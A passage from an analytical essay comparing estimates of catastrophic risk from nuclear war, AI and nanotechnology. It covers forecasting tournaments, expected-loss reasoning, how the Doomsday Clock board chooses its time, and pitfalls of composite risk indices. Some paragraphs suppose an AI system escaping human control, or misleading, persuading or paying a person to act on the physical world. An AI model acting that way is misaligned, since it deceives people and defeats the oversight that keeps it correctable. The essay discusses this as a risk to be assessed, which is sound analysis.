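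| Nuclear survey, 2024 | Nuclear experts | 2045 | At least 10 million dead | 5% | Not asked | Not asked |

The rows measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. Ord's figures include outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses its potential, while the tournament's extinction figures don't. Estimates of the same danger also differ widely. For nuclear war alone, published figures for the worst outcome over about a century range from 0.005%, in a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, to 1.58%, about 300 times as high.

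Whether AI or nuclear war ranks higher depends on the outcome being forecast. Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but thought AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures suggests that they expected roughly 2% of nuclear catastrophes and 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction. For the experts, the shares are about 7% and 25%. These are ratios of group medians and not anyone's actual opinion, but they suggest that people who rank AI above nuclear war do so largely because of P₂, since they expect an AI catastrophe to leave fewer survivors.

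AI specialists estimated the danger from AI and nuclear specialists estimated the danger from nuclear war, so the gap between the experts' figures of 12% and 8% could partly reflect a difference between the two professions. The nuclear estimate also comes from only 13 specialists.

Nanotechnology has almost disappeared from recent forecasts. The tournament had no question about it, and forecasters discussed it mainly as a tool, with some suggesting that an AI system might kill people with "nanobots". Its place alongside nuclear war in surveys therefore depends heavily on one informal poll from 2008. The poll's 5% figure reflects the guesses of a self-selected group about a technology that still doesn't exist, though the lack of recent estimates doesn't mean that the danger has gone.

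### The AI figures are history

The figures for AI are more out of date than the rest of the table. The 2008 survey and Ord's book predate the wide use of AI systems that can hold a general conversation, and the tournament's forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) later checked the short-range predictions on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters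 had given an average chance of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

Faster progress in AI should raise the old estimates at least a little. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AI that could cheaply replace human labour) would arrive by 2070. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. By the participants' reasoning, anyone who now thinks arrival by 2070 is much more likely than they did in 2022 should move towards the higher figures.

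The forecasters were wrong about how capable AI would be by 2025, but capability is different from danger. A system that solves hard mathematical problems may or may not escape human control. The institute found that people who did well on the short-range questions were about as worried about the long-range risks as people who did badly. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one based on no change and the other on the current trend continuing. Those formulas did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends.

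### Experts, superforecasters and a failure to persuade

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert in a forecasting tournament put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

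That is true in percentage points but less clear in ratios. Experts gave AI extinction about eight times the probability that superforecasters did, and nuclear extinction about seven times. The two groups were close only on the chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, which experts put at 8% and superforecasters at 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they agreed fairly well on the chance of a nuclear conflict but disagreed about nuclear winter, which would fit the scientific dispute over soot.

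The organisers had hoped that argument would narrow the gaps. In the tournament's four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote up their reasons and revised their numbers. They could earn bonuses for reasons that other people found persuasive. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay people for accuracy, so for the long-range questions the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

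Neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament.

Part of the reason may be practical. Several participants complained about the format in comments on the announcement. One said replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and that most of his teammates' notes were hasty and hard to read. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people best placed to explain the experts' worries had left.

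About 42% of the experts had already attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. All these dangers may share a cause, such as incompetent governments. Or some people may simply be more pessimistic, in which case debating the details of AI would be unlikely to change their minds.

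The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction from AI, compared with 3% for all AI experts. That group was only five people, so the result isn't strong evidence for the lower figure. The superforecasters were better at predicting other people's answers mostly because they were better at predicting one another's, and they are a small community whose members have talked about forecasting for years.

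More worryingly, in a separate survey, members of the public gave answers about a million times lower when asked for the chance of extinction as odds (1 in so many) instead of as a percentage. Percentages probably make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. A member of the institute's staff thought that superforecasters and experts would be less affected, which seems likely. But even if the change lowered their answers by a factor of only a thousand, a 3% chance would become 0.003%.

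### How the horizon changes the ranking

A constant 1% chance of nuclear war each year comes to about 63% over a century, so two people who give those different figures may hold the same opinion. Assuming a constant yearly chance is more reasonable for an old danger than for a new technology.

The tournament forecasts show how much this matters:

| Chance that over 10% of humanity dies | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
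|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war, nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

In 2022, superforecasters considered nuclear war fifty times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but only about twice as likely by 2100. The experts considered nuclear war almost three times as likely as AI to do so by 2030, but AI more likely by 2050. A government planning for the next parliament could therefore rank the two dangers differently from one planning for the next century, even if both used the same forecasts.

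The forecasts for nuclear war imply a fairly steady risk, roughly 0.05% or 0.06% a year for the superforecasters. The risk they gave for AI started near zero and grew. Since AI has advanced faster than they expected, the 2030 figures for AI are now the least trustworthy. But any technology that is still developing is likely to follow the same general pattern, ranking below existing dangers over a short horizon and possibly catching up over a longer one.

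### Multiplying the chance by the loss

Under the expected-loss rule, a planner ranks dangers by expected deaths, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. For example, a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people counts as 8 million deaths.

The rule has the advantage of stopping people from ignoring a disaster merely because it is unlikely. People buy fire insurance on the same reasoning. But using the rule to decide which dangers belong on the list allows Pascal's mugging, because any imagined technology can qualify if the imagined loss is large enough.

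Suppose someone claims that a machine nobody has designed has a 1 in 1 billion chance of killing everyone. Counting only people now alive, the expected loss is 8 lives, and a government could reasonably ignore it. But in his 2013 paper, Bostrom took 10¹⁶ as a cautious figure for the number of human lives the Earth could still support. Counting those lives raises the expected loss to 10 million, more than the 8 million from a 0.1% risk to everyone now alive, although nothing about the machine has changed. If a critic then cuts the probability by a factor of a thousand, the scenario's inventor can assume that future people will settle space, which increases the loss by a factor of much more than a thousand.

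Counting only living people limits this problem, because the loss can't exceed 8 billion lives, but it also removes the main reason for treating extinction as worse than other disasters. A better solution is to use the rule only to decide how much to spend on dangers that have already passed the other tests, the first of which is the specific route that Ord and colleagues asked for.

Even for dangers that pass the test, the answer is only as reliable as the probability estimate. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the 0.12% estimate from the sceptical participants in the AI project implies 9.6 million expected deaths, while the concerned participants' 20% implies 1.6 billion.

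The rule also leaves out how much good the next dollar would do. When the tournament's organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought nuclear war was the more likely catastrophe. They gave nuclear war more than AI only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on these dangers. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI risk was underfunded at the time.

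### Are the numbers fit for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. A probability can be estimated from similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, or by subjective judgement. AI extinction has no similar past events and no such theory, so only judgement is left, and they saw no reason for the public to defer to it.

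They also doubted that a good forecasting record helps, because ordinary scoring barely tests people on very rare events. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose the true chance of each of a thousand unrelated disasters is 1 in a million, and a forecaster says 1% every time. Almost certainly none of them happens, and the forecaster's scores add up to 1,000 × 0.01², or 0.1. A single forecast of 50% on an election scores 0.25. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate small risks by a factor of 10,000 and still have an excellent record.

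*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), written by people who run forecasting tournaments, concedes much of this. It says that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The AI project was partly an attempt to address these problems by looking for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change minds on either side.

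One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid judging likelihood, because they have to divide money between dangers and sometimes an action that reduces one risk increases another. Beard and colleagues argue that such choices require numbers. A minister who refuses to estimate the danger from AI and spends nothing on it has still acted as though it were small, and critics could at least challenge an explicit figure. This is a good argument for writing estimates down, but it doesn't make them accurate. It is also compatible with publishing a range instead of a single figure.

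Another reply is that the objection would also justify ignoring nuclear war, since nobody has a reliable probability for that either, and few people think governments should ignore it. The comparison is only partly fair, because nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, and analysts can study false alarms and crises that really happened. But it does show that a danger can justify serious action without an agreed probability, as when American and Soviet leaders installed a hotline between their capitals in 1963.

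Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that governments adopt policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible, such as better defences against cyberattacks. Baum had similarly argued in 2020 that people should take any action that reduces a risk and has no downside, whatever the size of the risk, so an estimate of the risk matters only when it would change the decision.

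A probability estimate could change the decision on policies that require large sacrifices, such as halting a promising line of AI research, but the available estimates are least reliable here. Under the expected-loss rule, even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% implies millions of expected deaths, enough to justify large sacrifices if the estimate is right. The rule doesn't settle the matter, because the dispute is over whether to trust such a small estimate when nobody can distinguish it from one a hundred times smaller.

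## How the Doomsday Clock decides what to count

The people who set the Doomsday Clock combine all the dangers they count into a single time, instead of giving each danger a probability as forecasters do. As a result, nobody can tell from the time alone which dangers they counted or how much each one mattered.

### Who sets the time

The Clock started as a magazine cover. In 1947 an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the atomic bomb, to design it. She drew a clock to suggest that people had little time left to get the weapons under control. According to *The Doomsday Clockwork* (Benedict, 2017), she put the hand at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye".

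From 1947 until his death in 1973, Eugene Rabinowitch, the *Bulletin*'s editor, decided when to move the Clock. He talked to scientists and officials in many countries, chose a time and explained his reasons in the magazine. He first moved it in 1949, to three minutes to midnight, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. After he died, a board took over. Kennette Benedict, who ran the *Bulletin* from 2005 to 2015, calls it the Science and Security Board, but that body dates only from 2008. According to *Science and Security Board*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a vote that year split the old Board of Directors into one board that looks after the organisation and another that sets the Clock.

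Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist who chairs the board that sets the Clock, described the process to the podcaster Liron Shapira in early 2026. Members work in groups by subject and write papers on what worries them. The groups present their findings to one another, and the whole board argues until it reaches a consensus. It also consults a Board of Sponsors, which in 2026 included eight Nobel laureates.

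The board normally announces the time in January and doesn't try to follow every crisis. Nobody moved the hand during the Cuban missile crisis because, Benedict says, people knew too little about it at the time. In 1963, after the two sides had installed a hotline and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, Rabinowitch moved it back from seven minutes to twelve. (Benedict mistakenly describes the treaty as a ban on underground tests, the only kind it allowed.) He wanted the Clock to show "basic changes in the level of continuous danger", a phrase the directors repeated in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *5 minutes to midnight* (2007). That aim is sensible, but it means the Clock doesn't show how dangerous a particular week is.

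### What midnight means

Midnight stands for the end of civilisation, not necessarily human extinction. Holz told Shapira that some people might still be alive at midnight, but without electricity, phones or functioning governments. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017), the board explained "existential" as "dangerous to the whole of humanity or to modern civilization as we know it".

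Neither explanation requires the loss to be permanent, so this is a much lower bar than Bostrom's or Ord's. The Clock's keepers don't always follow their own definition. In the same interview, Holz said that people were closer than ever "to the end of humanity by our own hand".

### A judgement and not a probability

In January 2026 the board set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The setting doesn't represent a probability of catastrophe. Holz said there was "no math involved" in choosing it.

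Benedict says the board uses data, including the number and kinds of nuclear weapons, the carbon dioxide in the air, the acidity of the oceans and the rate at which the sea is rising. She compares the members to doctors, who read laboratory tests and talk to the patient before making a diagnosis. Her successor, Rachel Bronson, said in a 2021 interview reprinted in Esquire's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026) that it was very uncomfortable for the experts to have to "set aside all nuance" and say whether things were getting better, getting worse or staying the same.

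An artist chose the Clock's first setting, and each later one is mostly a correction to the one before it, so the direction of a move is more informative than the time itself. However, the board sometimes compares distant years directly. Bronson said that in 2018, when it chose two minutes to midnight, the board thought the world was as dangerous as in 1953, when the Clock had last shown that time.

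Benedict and Holz both deny that the Clock is a prediction, yet Bronson told *Esquire* that it "represents the likelihood of a man-made global catastrophe". The two positions are closer than they sound. Calling a road dangerous implies something about future crashes, even without saying when or how many. The board is also making a claim about the future, but it is too vague to check.

Holz would like to replace some of this with a "doomsday equation". He thinks the chance that civilisation ends over roughly the next century, from any cause, is most likely 30% or 40% and might be as high as 50%. He would be shocked if it were below 20%. The median expert in the forecasting tournament also gave 20%, but for an arguably less severe outcome. Working on the equation has persuaded Holz that the links between dangers matter most, because even a mild link can radically change the total risk. These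 are one member's figures, and the board has not adopted them.

### The 2007 decision

When Benedict arrived in October 2005, the *Bulletin* was short of money and its articles ranged over human rights and regional wars. She told Mecklin (2025) in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* that she wanted to return it to science and technology, redesign the Clock, and count other technologies and climate change as well as nuclear weapons. Some directors objected that this would dilute the mission. She replied that the founders had been interested in all sorts of technologies, harmful and useful. The *Bulletin*'s concern about the climate also went back decades. In 1978 it ran a cover story on whether mankind was warming the Earth, and the answer was an "unqualified yes".

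On 17 January 2007, at a joint press conference in Washington and London, the directors moved the hand from seven minutes to midnight to five. Most of their statement was about nuclear weapons, including North Korea's first test, Iran's ambitions, and the 26,000 warheads that the United States and Russia still held. But they added that they had examined other human-made threats, as in past years, and concluded that the dangers of climate change were "nearly as dire" as those of nuclear weapons.

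In *Doomsday draws two minutes closer*, a report for *Nature*'s news service, Brumfiel (2007) says that the threats the directors considered included nanotechnology and bioterrorism. The directors' statement mentions neither, but nanotechnology does appear in an overview of the Clock that the *Bulletin* issued at the same time, and which a blogger copied that day under the title *hmmm* (2007). According to the overview, the Clock monitors the means by which humankind could "obliterate itself". It lists nuclear weapons "first and foremost", followed by climate-changing technologies and by developments in the life sciences and nanotechnology "that could inflict irrevocable harm".

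The overview's examples are insect-sized missiles and microscopic carriers for dangerous germs. It stresses combining nanotechnology with chemical and biological weapons, explosives or missiles. Nanotechnology would have made these existing kinds of weapon smaller and harder to stop, but the overview doesn't explain how tiny missiles would end civilisation.

Together, the two documents show that the *Bulletin* watched more threats than it counted when setting the clock. It cited climate change as a reason for moving the hand, but there is no sign that nanotechnology, which it also watched, affected the time.

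The *Bulletin* was also unsure how bad climate change would be. The directors wrote in the statement that within three to four decades it could do "drastic" harm to the habitats societies depend on. The press release, *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes*, quotes the same sentence with "irremediable" instead of "drastic", and of the two, only irremediable harm could count as existential.

Some of the supporting evidence was weak too. The directors wrote that if nobody cut emissions, the world would warm by 2.8°C by the end of the century, "causing a sea-level rise of about 80 feet", with 250 million people displaced in China alone. They gave no date for the rise, so most readers would have assumed it would happen by 2100. A few weeks later the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, projected a rise of less than 60 centimetres (about 2 feet)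 by the 2090s, though it left out any rapid increase in the flow of ice into the sea. There were better reasons to worry about the climate. A rise of 80 feet would probably take many centuries, so it couldn't support a comparison with a nuclear war that might start the same day.

The announcement was a great success with the press, and CNN broadcast it live. The *Chicago Tribune* complained, as some directors had, that climate change diluted the message. Benedict told Mecklin, whom she appointed editor in chief in 2014, that she had no regrets. He remembered board members still arguing about it when he joined.

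### The rule that emerged

Bronson stated the rule most clearly in a 2023 essay for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute. People had long asked, she wrote, whether the Clock measured how close humanity was to nuclear annihilation or to destroying itself "with technologies of its own making". In 1947 nobody needed to choose, because only one technology could destroy humanity. The board chose the second answer when it added climate change.

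Under this inclusion rule, people must have made the danger, and it must be able to destroy civilisation. The first requirement excludes asteroids and supervolcanoes, and the second is a version of the harm condition. The rule doesn't require a complete route to the catastrophe or set a minimum likelihood, so in principle it could admit almost any invention about which someone can tell a frightening enough story. Bronson ended the essay with a much shorter list, writing that the Clock was about unmitigated climate change and nuclear weapons.

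In 2013, Benedict defended pairing climate change with nuclear war. *Kennette Benedict*, published by the Center for Climate & Security, gives her three reasons: people cause both problems, nobody treats either with enough sustained concern, and governments can solve them only by cooperating. These are good reasons for an organisation to work on both, but they don't show that climate change belongs beside nuclear war, because all three were also true of the damage to the ozone layer, which was endurable.

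The board also applies the first part of the rule loosely. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025), it worried about bird flu spreading to farm animals and people, and in 2026 it worried about cuts to American public health agencies. Neither is a dangerous technology, though the cuts could leave people less able to survive one.

### Nanotechnology, AI and mirror life since 2007

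The board later dropped nanotechnology. Its 2017 statement has a section on threats from emerging technologies that covers cyberattacks, autonomous machines and gene editing but not nanotechnology. Its 2024 and 2026 pages on disruptive technologies also leave it out, and the board did not explain the omission in any of these places.

AI moved in the other direction. In the foreword to the 2017 statement, Bronson wrote that innovations in biology, AI and the cyber realm might come to pose challenges on the scale of nuclear weapons and climate change, and that the board was keeping "a watchful eye" on them. In the statement itself, the board warned that without good governance the risks from autonomous machines could become existential "in coming decades", and that weapons that choose to kill without human supervision would be particularly worrying. AI was now on the list of things to watch,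 roughly where nanotechnology had been ten years earlier.

By January 2024, ChatGPT had been out for more than a year and hundreds of experts had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the board acknowledged that some respected experts feared an existential risk from AI but called the point "highly contested", since others thought such talk was speculative and distracted from present harms. The board argued that AI can do physical damage only if it is linked to something that can change the physical world. If the nuclear launch button were connected to ChatGPT, humanity would certainly face an existential threat, but the threat "would be from nuclear weapons, not AI".

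This argument has two weaknesses. The link to the physical world could be a person whom an AI system has misled, persuaded or paid, so keeping AI away from machinery doesn't remove that link. And blaming only the weapon ignores AI's contribution as a risk factor. Holz now seems to accept the second point. He asked Shapira whether a nuclear war started by a malfunctioning AI system would be "because of nuclear weapons or because of AI", and he prefers to compare a world that has a given danger with one that doesn't.

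The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) concentrates on three uses of AI. The United States, Russia and China are building it into their armed forces. It might help someone design a germ that people have no effective defence against, and it could flood public debate with falsehoods, which would make every other danger harder to deal with. The Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026) covers the military use in more detail. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision on nuclear weapons, but that AI might conceivably become part of the systems supporting that decision. The Bulletin's board replied that relying too heavily on systems whose workings nobody can see could be a serious danger even with a human in charge.

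In all three cases, AI is mainly a risk factor or a way for more people to do harm. The board did not mention loss of control, the danger that worried many of the 2023 signatories most.

Mirror life gained prominence much faster. The board didn't mention it in its opening summary of January 2025, a month after scientists published their warning, but in January 2026 it called mirror life "a potentially existential threat to all life on Earth" and asked governments to take all feasible steps to prevent it. Holz said he hadn't known of the subject a few years earlier, and that the board's biologists give the most terrifying presentation every year.

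Neither mirror bacteria nor molecular nanotechnology exists, so the board can't be excluding things merely because nobody has built them. More likely, it includes a danger when specialists in the field agree on a warning and a board member understands it well enough to present it. Far more experts warned about AI in 2024, but others of equal standing publicly contradicted them. This explanation is only an inference from a few cases, since the board has not written down how it chooses. Such a practice is reasonable for a board of generalists, who have to rely on specialists, but it will tend to miss dangers whose specialists disagree, are few, or aren't represented on the board.

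### What Holz said about AI

Shapira, who considers loss of control over AI the most likely way for humanity to die, pressed Holz on that risk. Shapira put the chance that people lose control of a superintelligent AI system by 2050 at about 50%. Holz said he would probably end up at 10% or 20%, with large uncertainties, and was open to a much higher figure.

Holz's 10–20% estimate was for losing control of AI. He was "more fuzzy" about what would happen next and declined to say that everyone would then be doomed, so Shapira's later treatment of the figure as the chance that AI kills everybody goes beyond what Holz said. In Baum's terms, Holz estimated the chance of the event but not the chance that it would be existential.

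Even so, a 10% chance is enormous, and Shapira complained that nobody could learn of it from the 2026 statement. Holz conceded that the board "may not explicitly list" this danger and offered to reread the statement, but said the danger was one of the reasons for the board's growing concern about AI. He said the board had certainly discussed it and would probably be more specific in future.

The keepers have disagreed with one another about AI. In February 2024 Bronson said that "we're not yet convinced that it's existential" and that AI might still be a tool people control. Another member, the arms-control expert Jon Wolfsthal, has since praised as "compelling" a book's argument that superhuman AI would almost certainly wipe out humanity. Holz thought this was consistent with the statement, since both are calls for government action. But a government would respond very differently to a danger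 that makes other dangers worse than to one that will almost certainly kill everyone.

### One time for many dangers

Without stated weights for each threat, the Clock's time can conceal disagreements like the one over AI. A board whose members are all moderately worried could choose the same time as a board split between the terrified and the unconcerned. Holz told Shapira that the board treats nuclear weapons, climate change, biology, AI and disinformation equally "because they're all equally a concern". In 2007, however, the directors ranked climate change second, and in the foreword to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018) the nuclear landscape "takes center stage". Either the weights change from year to year, or the emphasis in the text doesn't closely reflect them.

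Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, a sceptical piece from January 2016, quotes Mecklin's reply when asked how the board sets the time. "We don't reveal the exact specifics," he said, "just because that's the policy." He added that the time came from the best judgement of top experts, not from an equation. Holz has since been more open about the procedure. Relying on judgement is acceptable, because most probability estimates for these dangers rely on it too. But the organisers of the forecasting tournament published separate figures for each danger and each group, so outsiders could see where people disagreed. The board could do the same and still announce a single time.

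The writer in *Scientific American* also complained that by starting the Clock at seven minutes, Langsdorf had left her successors little room to move the hand forward, though plenty to move it back. With three minutes left, the writer asked whether they would have to start counting in seconds. The next move, in 2017, was half a minute, and since 2020 the board has given the time in seconds. In 2025 it moved the hand by one second and explained that, so close to the precipice, even a single second should count as a sign of extreme danger.

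This makes the size of a move hard to interpret. In 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, the board moved the hand from fourteen minutes before midnight to nine, a move of 300 seconds, or 36% of the time remaining. The move in 2026 was four seconds, or 4.5%. Nothing the board has published supports measuring moves either in seconds or as a share of the time remaining, so these figures don't establish that 1998 was a far worse year for the world. The board can keep making smaller moves indefinitely, but each will give the public less information than the last.

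It is even harder to compare clock settings from before and after 2007, when the board widened the clock's scope. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war has a 1% chance of ending civilisation each year and all other man-made dangers together have a 0.5% chance. Once the board starts counting the other dangers, the total risk it measures rises by half, although the dangers themselves haven't changed. When the directors moved the hand from seven minutes to five, they didn't say how much of the move was due to North Korea and how much to the wider scope.

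Bronson would answer that the older settings were already complete, because in the early years nuclear weapons were the only technology able to destroy civilisation. That is convincing for 1953 but less so for the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was secretly running a huge biological weapons programme. The older settings were also less purely nuclear than the critics imply, since the reasons for the moves in 1980 and 1981 included the gulf between rich and poor countries and the repression of human rights.

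Before 2007 the Clock's keepers moved its hand towards midnight ten times and away from it seven times. Since then they have moved it towards midnight nine times and away once, in 2010. The world may have become more dangerous, but a board that follows four or five dangers can also nearly always find one that is getting worse. In January 2016 it left the hand where it was, even though the Iran nuclear deal had been reached a few months earlier and the Paris climate agreement a few weeks earlier.

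The Clock also combines fast dangers with slow ones. A nuclear war could be over in hours, while the melting of the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more, so the *Scientific American* writer joked that one minute on the Clock could be anything from a day to a hundred years. Bronson admitted in her 2023 essay that the different time scales confuse people. Her explanation supports the critics' point that the two dangers differ. She wrote that climate change has gradations, with some low-lying islands already disappearing, whereas it is hard to imagine a nuclear exchange staying so local or so slow.

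Benedict replied that asking whether climate change or nuclear war is worse is like standing in a burning house and arguing over whether to die of smoke or a falling timber. That comparison helps someone decide whether to worry, but it does not help a government with a limited budget decide which threat to address first. Holz gave a better reply. He agreed that climate change alone will not be on the level of a full-scale nuclear war in the coming decades, but argued that it can make such a war more likely by causing shortages, migration and conflict. If he is right, the board should count climate change as a risk factor for nuclear war and say so, instead of presenting it as an equal threat.

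### Measuring and campaigning

Benedict has been open about valuing the Clock as publicity. She told Mecklin that communications staff at the MacArthur Foundation, where she worked before, "drooled over" it, and that their enthusiasm helped persuade her to take the job. A 2015 University of Chicago profile quotes her as wanting to use "this communications instrument more intensively" and reports that more than 2,000 media outlets covered that year's announcement. The directors who widened the Clock's scope in 2007 were also responsible for the finances of a struggling magazine. The 2008 reorganisation reduced this conflict of interest.

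She rejected the charge that the Clock is a scare tactic with a political agenda. She wrote in 2017 that survival is not a partisan cause and that the keepers had moved the hand away from midnight "almost as often" as towards it. That overstated it, since they had moved it away eight times and towards midnight fourteen times. She said they had moved it as often under Republican presidents as under Democratic ones. Six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republicans, which is a better defence against the charge of bias than the one she gave.

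The language has become more partisan since. In 2026 the board called on Congress to "repudiate President Trump's war on renewable energy" and described his administration's research cuts as driven by ignorance. The board may be right on both points, but readers who disagree with its politics now have an excuse to ignore its warning about nuclear weapons. The directors who feared diluting the mission might have recognised this problem.

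A campaigner can still be accurate, but the board may choose a time for its effect. It came close to admitting this in 2025, when it wrote that by moving the hand one second "we send a stark signal". But in 1991, when the Cold War was over and the superpowers had agreed to deep cuts in their arsenals, the Clock's keepers moved the hand back to seventeen minutes, further from midnight than it had ever been. People who only wanted to frighten the public would not have done that.

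## Indices, national registers and written rules for inclusion

A composite index combines separate scores into one number by a fixed formula, so its makers have to publish the weight they give each danger. Anyone can then check the arithmetic and see how much the result depends on which dangers are included. The board that sets the Doomsday Clock doesn't publish the weight it gives each danger.

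### Building an index

The work has five steps:

1. Choose the dangers.
2. Choose something measurable, called a proxy, to stand for each one.
3. Convert the measurements to a common scale, such as 0 to 10.
4. Decide how much weight each danger gets.
5. Combine the weighted scores.

The second step can settle the result before anyone does the sums. Take nuclear war, and suppose the index-maker counts warheads. The world had about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. A common way to convert a measurement x to a scale of 0 to 10 is

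score = 10 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

On a 0-to-10 index of nuclear warheads, with zero warheads as the lowest value and 70,000 as the highest, today's score is 1.7. If the index counts nuclear-armed states instead, the score is 10, because there are now nine, as many as there have ever been at once. Both counts are reasonable, but neither measures how well the leaders of those states get on.

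Molecular nanotechnology is even harder to index because nobody has built the machines, so there are none to count. Counts of patents or research papers would measure interest in the technology rather than its danger.

Risk indices usually rely on scores from experts. The World Economic Forum surveys experts for its annual *Global Risks Report*, and more than 900 contributed to the 2026 edition, according to a comparison of such reports by the World Academy of Art and Science. For some years the Forum asked respondents to rate each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 4, but left them to decide what the numbers meant. One person might give a 4 to a bad year for an industry, while another might reserve it for the end of civilisation. Averages of such scores can show whether respondents are becoming more worried, but they don't measure how dangerous a risk is.

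### Adding a danger and lowering the score

Suppose an index scores nuclear war at 8, climate change at 6 and AI at 4, for an average of 6. If the index-maker adds nanotechnology with a score of 1, the average falls to 4.75. A newspaper could then report that the world has become about a fifth safer, although no danger has shrunk and the index now includes one more.

Any new entry that scores below the current average lowers that average. Splitting an existing entry can raise it. If the index-maker divides nuclear war into deliberate and accidental war and scores each at 8, the average of the original index rises from 6 to 6.5.

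Other formulas behave differently:

| Way of combining | Nuclear 8, climate 6, AI 4 | With nanotechnology at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 4.75 |
| Weighted average (weights 5, 3, 2 and 1) | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Geometric mean | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Sum | 18 | 19 |
| Highest score | 8 | 8 |

Weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. The geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*th root, makes it worse. The United Nations sensibly uses a geometric mean in its Human Development Index, where low scores are bad, so that a country can't fully make up for poor health with high incomes. But in an index of dangers, where low scores are good, one trivial entry can pull down the whole figure.

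The sum at least moves in the right direction, but it increases with the length of the list. Splitting nuclear war into two entries would raise it from 18 to 26. Using the highest score avoids both problems but ignores every danger except the worst, so AI's score could rise from 4 to 7 without changing the index.

The best formula gives the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. If the scores stood for tenths of a percentage point a year, the first three dangers would give a total of 1.79%, and nanotechnology would raise it to 1.89%. A new entry can never lower this total, and splitting an entry barely changes it as long as the parts add up to the original probability. But the formula requires probabilities for comparable outcomes, and it assumes the dangers are independent. An expert's score of 8 out of 10 is not a probability, and for AI the available estimates of probability differ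 by a factor of more than a hundred.

Changes to the list also have a simple remedy, which is to calculate the old and new versions of the index for the same year and join them, as statisticians do when they change the basket of goods in a price index. In the example, the old index stands at 6 and the new one at 4.75 in the year nanotechnology arrives. If the new one reaches 5 a year later, the joined series goes from 6 to 6 × 5/4.75, or about 6.3, correctly showing a small rise. The *Bulletin* could have done something similar in 2007 by announcing what the time would have been for nuclear weapons alone.

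### Twelve risks, then five

In February 2015 the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report it had commissioned, by Dennis Pamlin of the foundation and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report's list is one of the few with a written inclusion rule, and it includes AI and nanotechnology alongside nuclear war.

Pamlin and Armstrong included risks with a potentially "infinite impact", meaning that all human life ends, or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. They took the idea partly from Bostrom's work on existential risk. They also included any risk that could reach the "infinite threshold", their term for a disaster large enough to start a chain of events that leads first to a collapse and later to an infinite impact. They relied mostly on this second criterion, since by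 their own account none of the twelve risks they listed was likely to have an infinite impact directly, and some physically couldn't.

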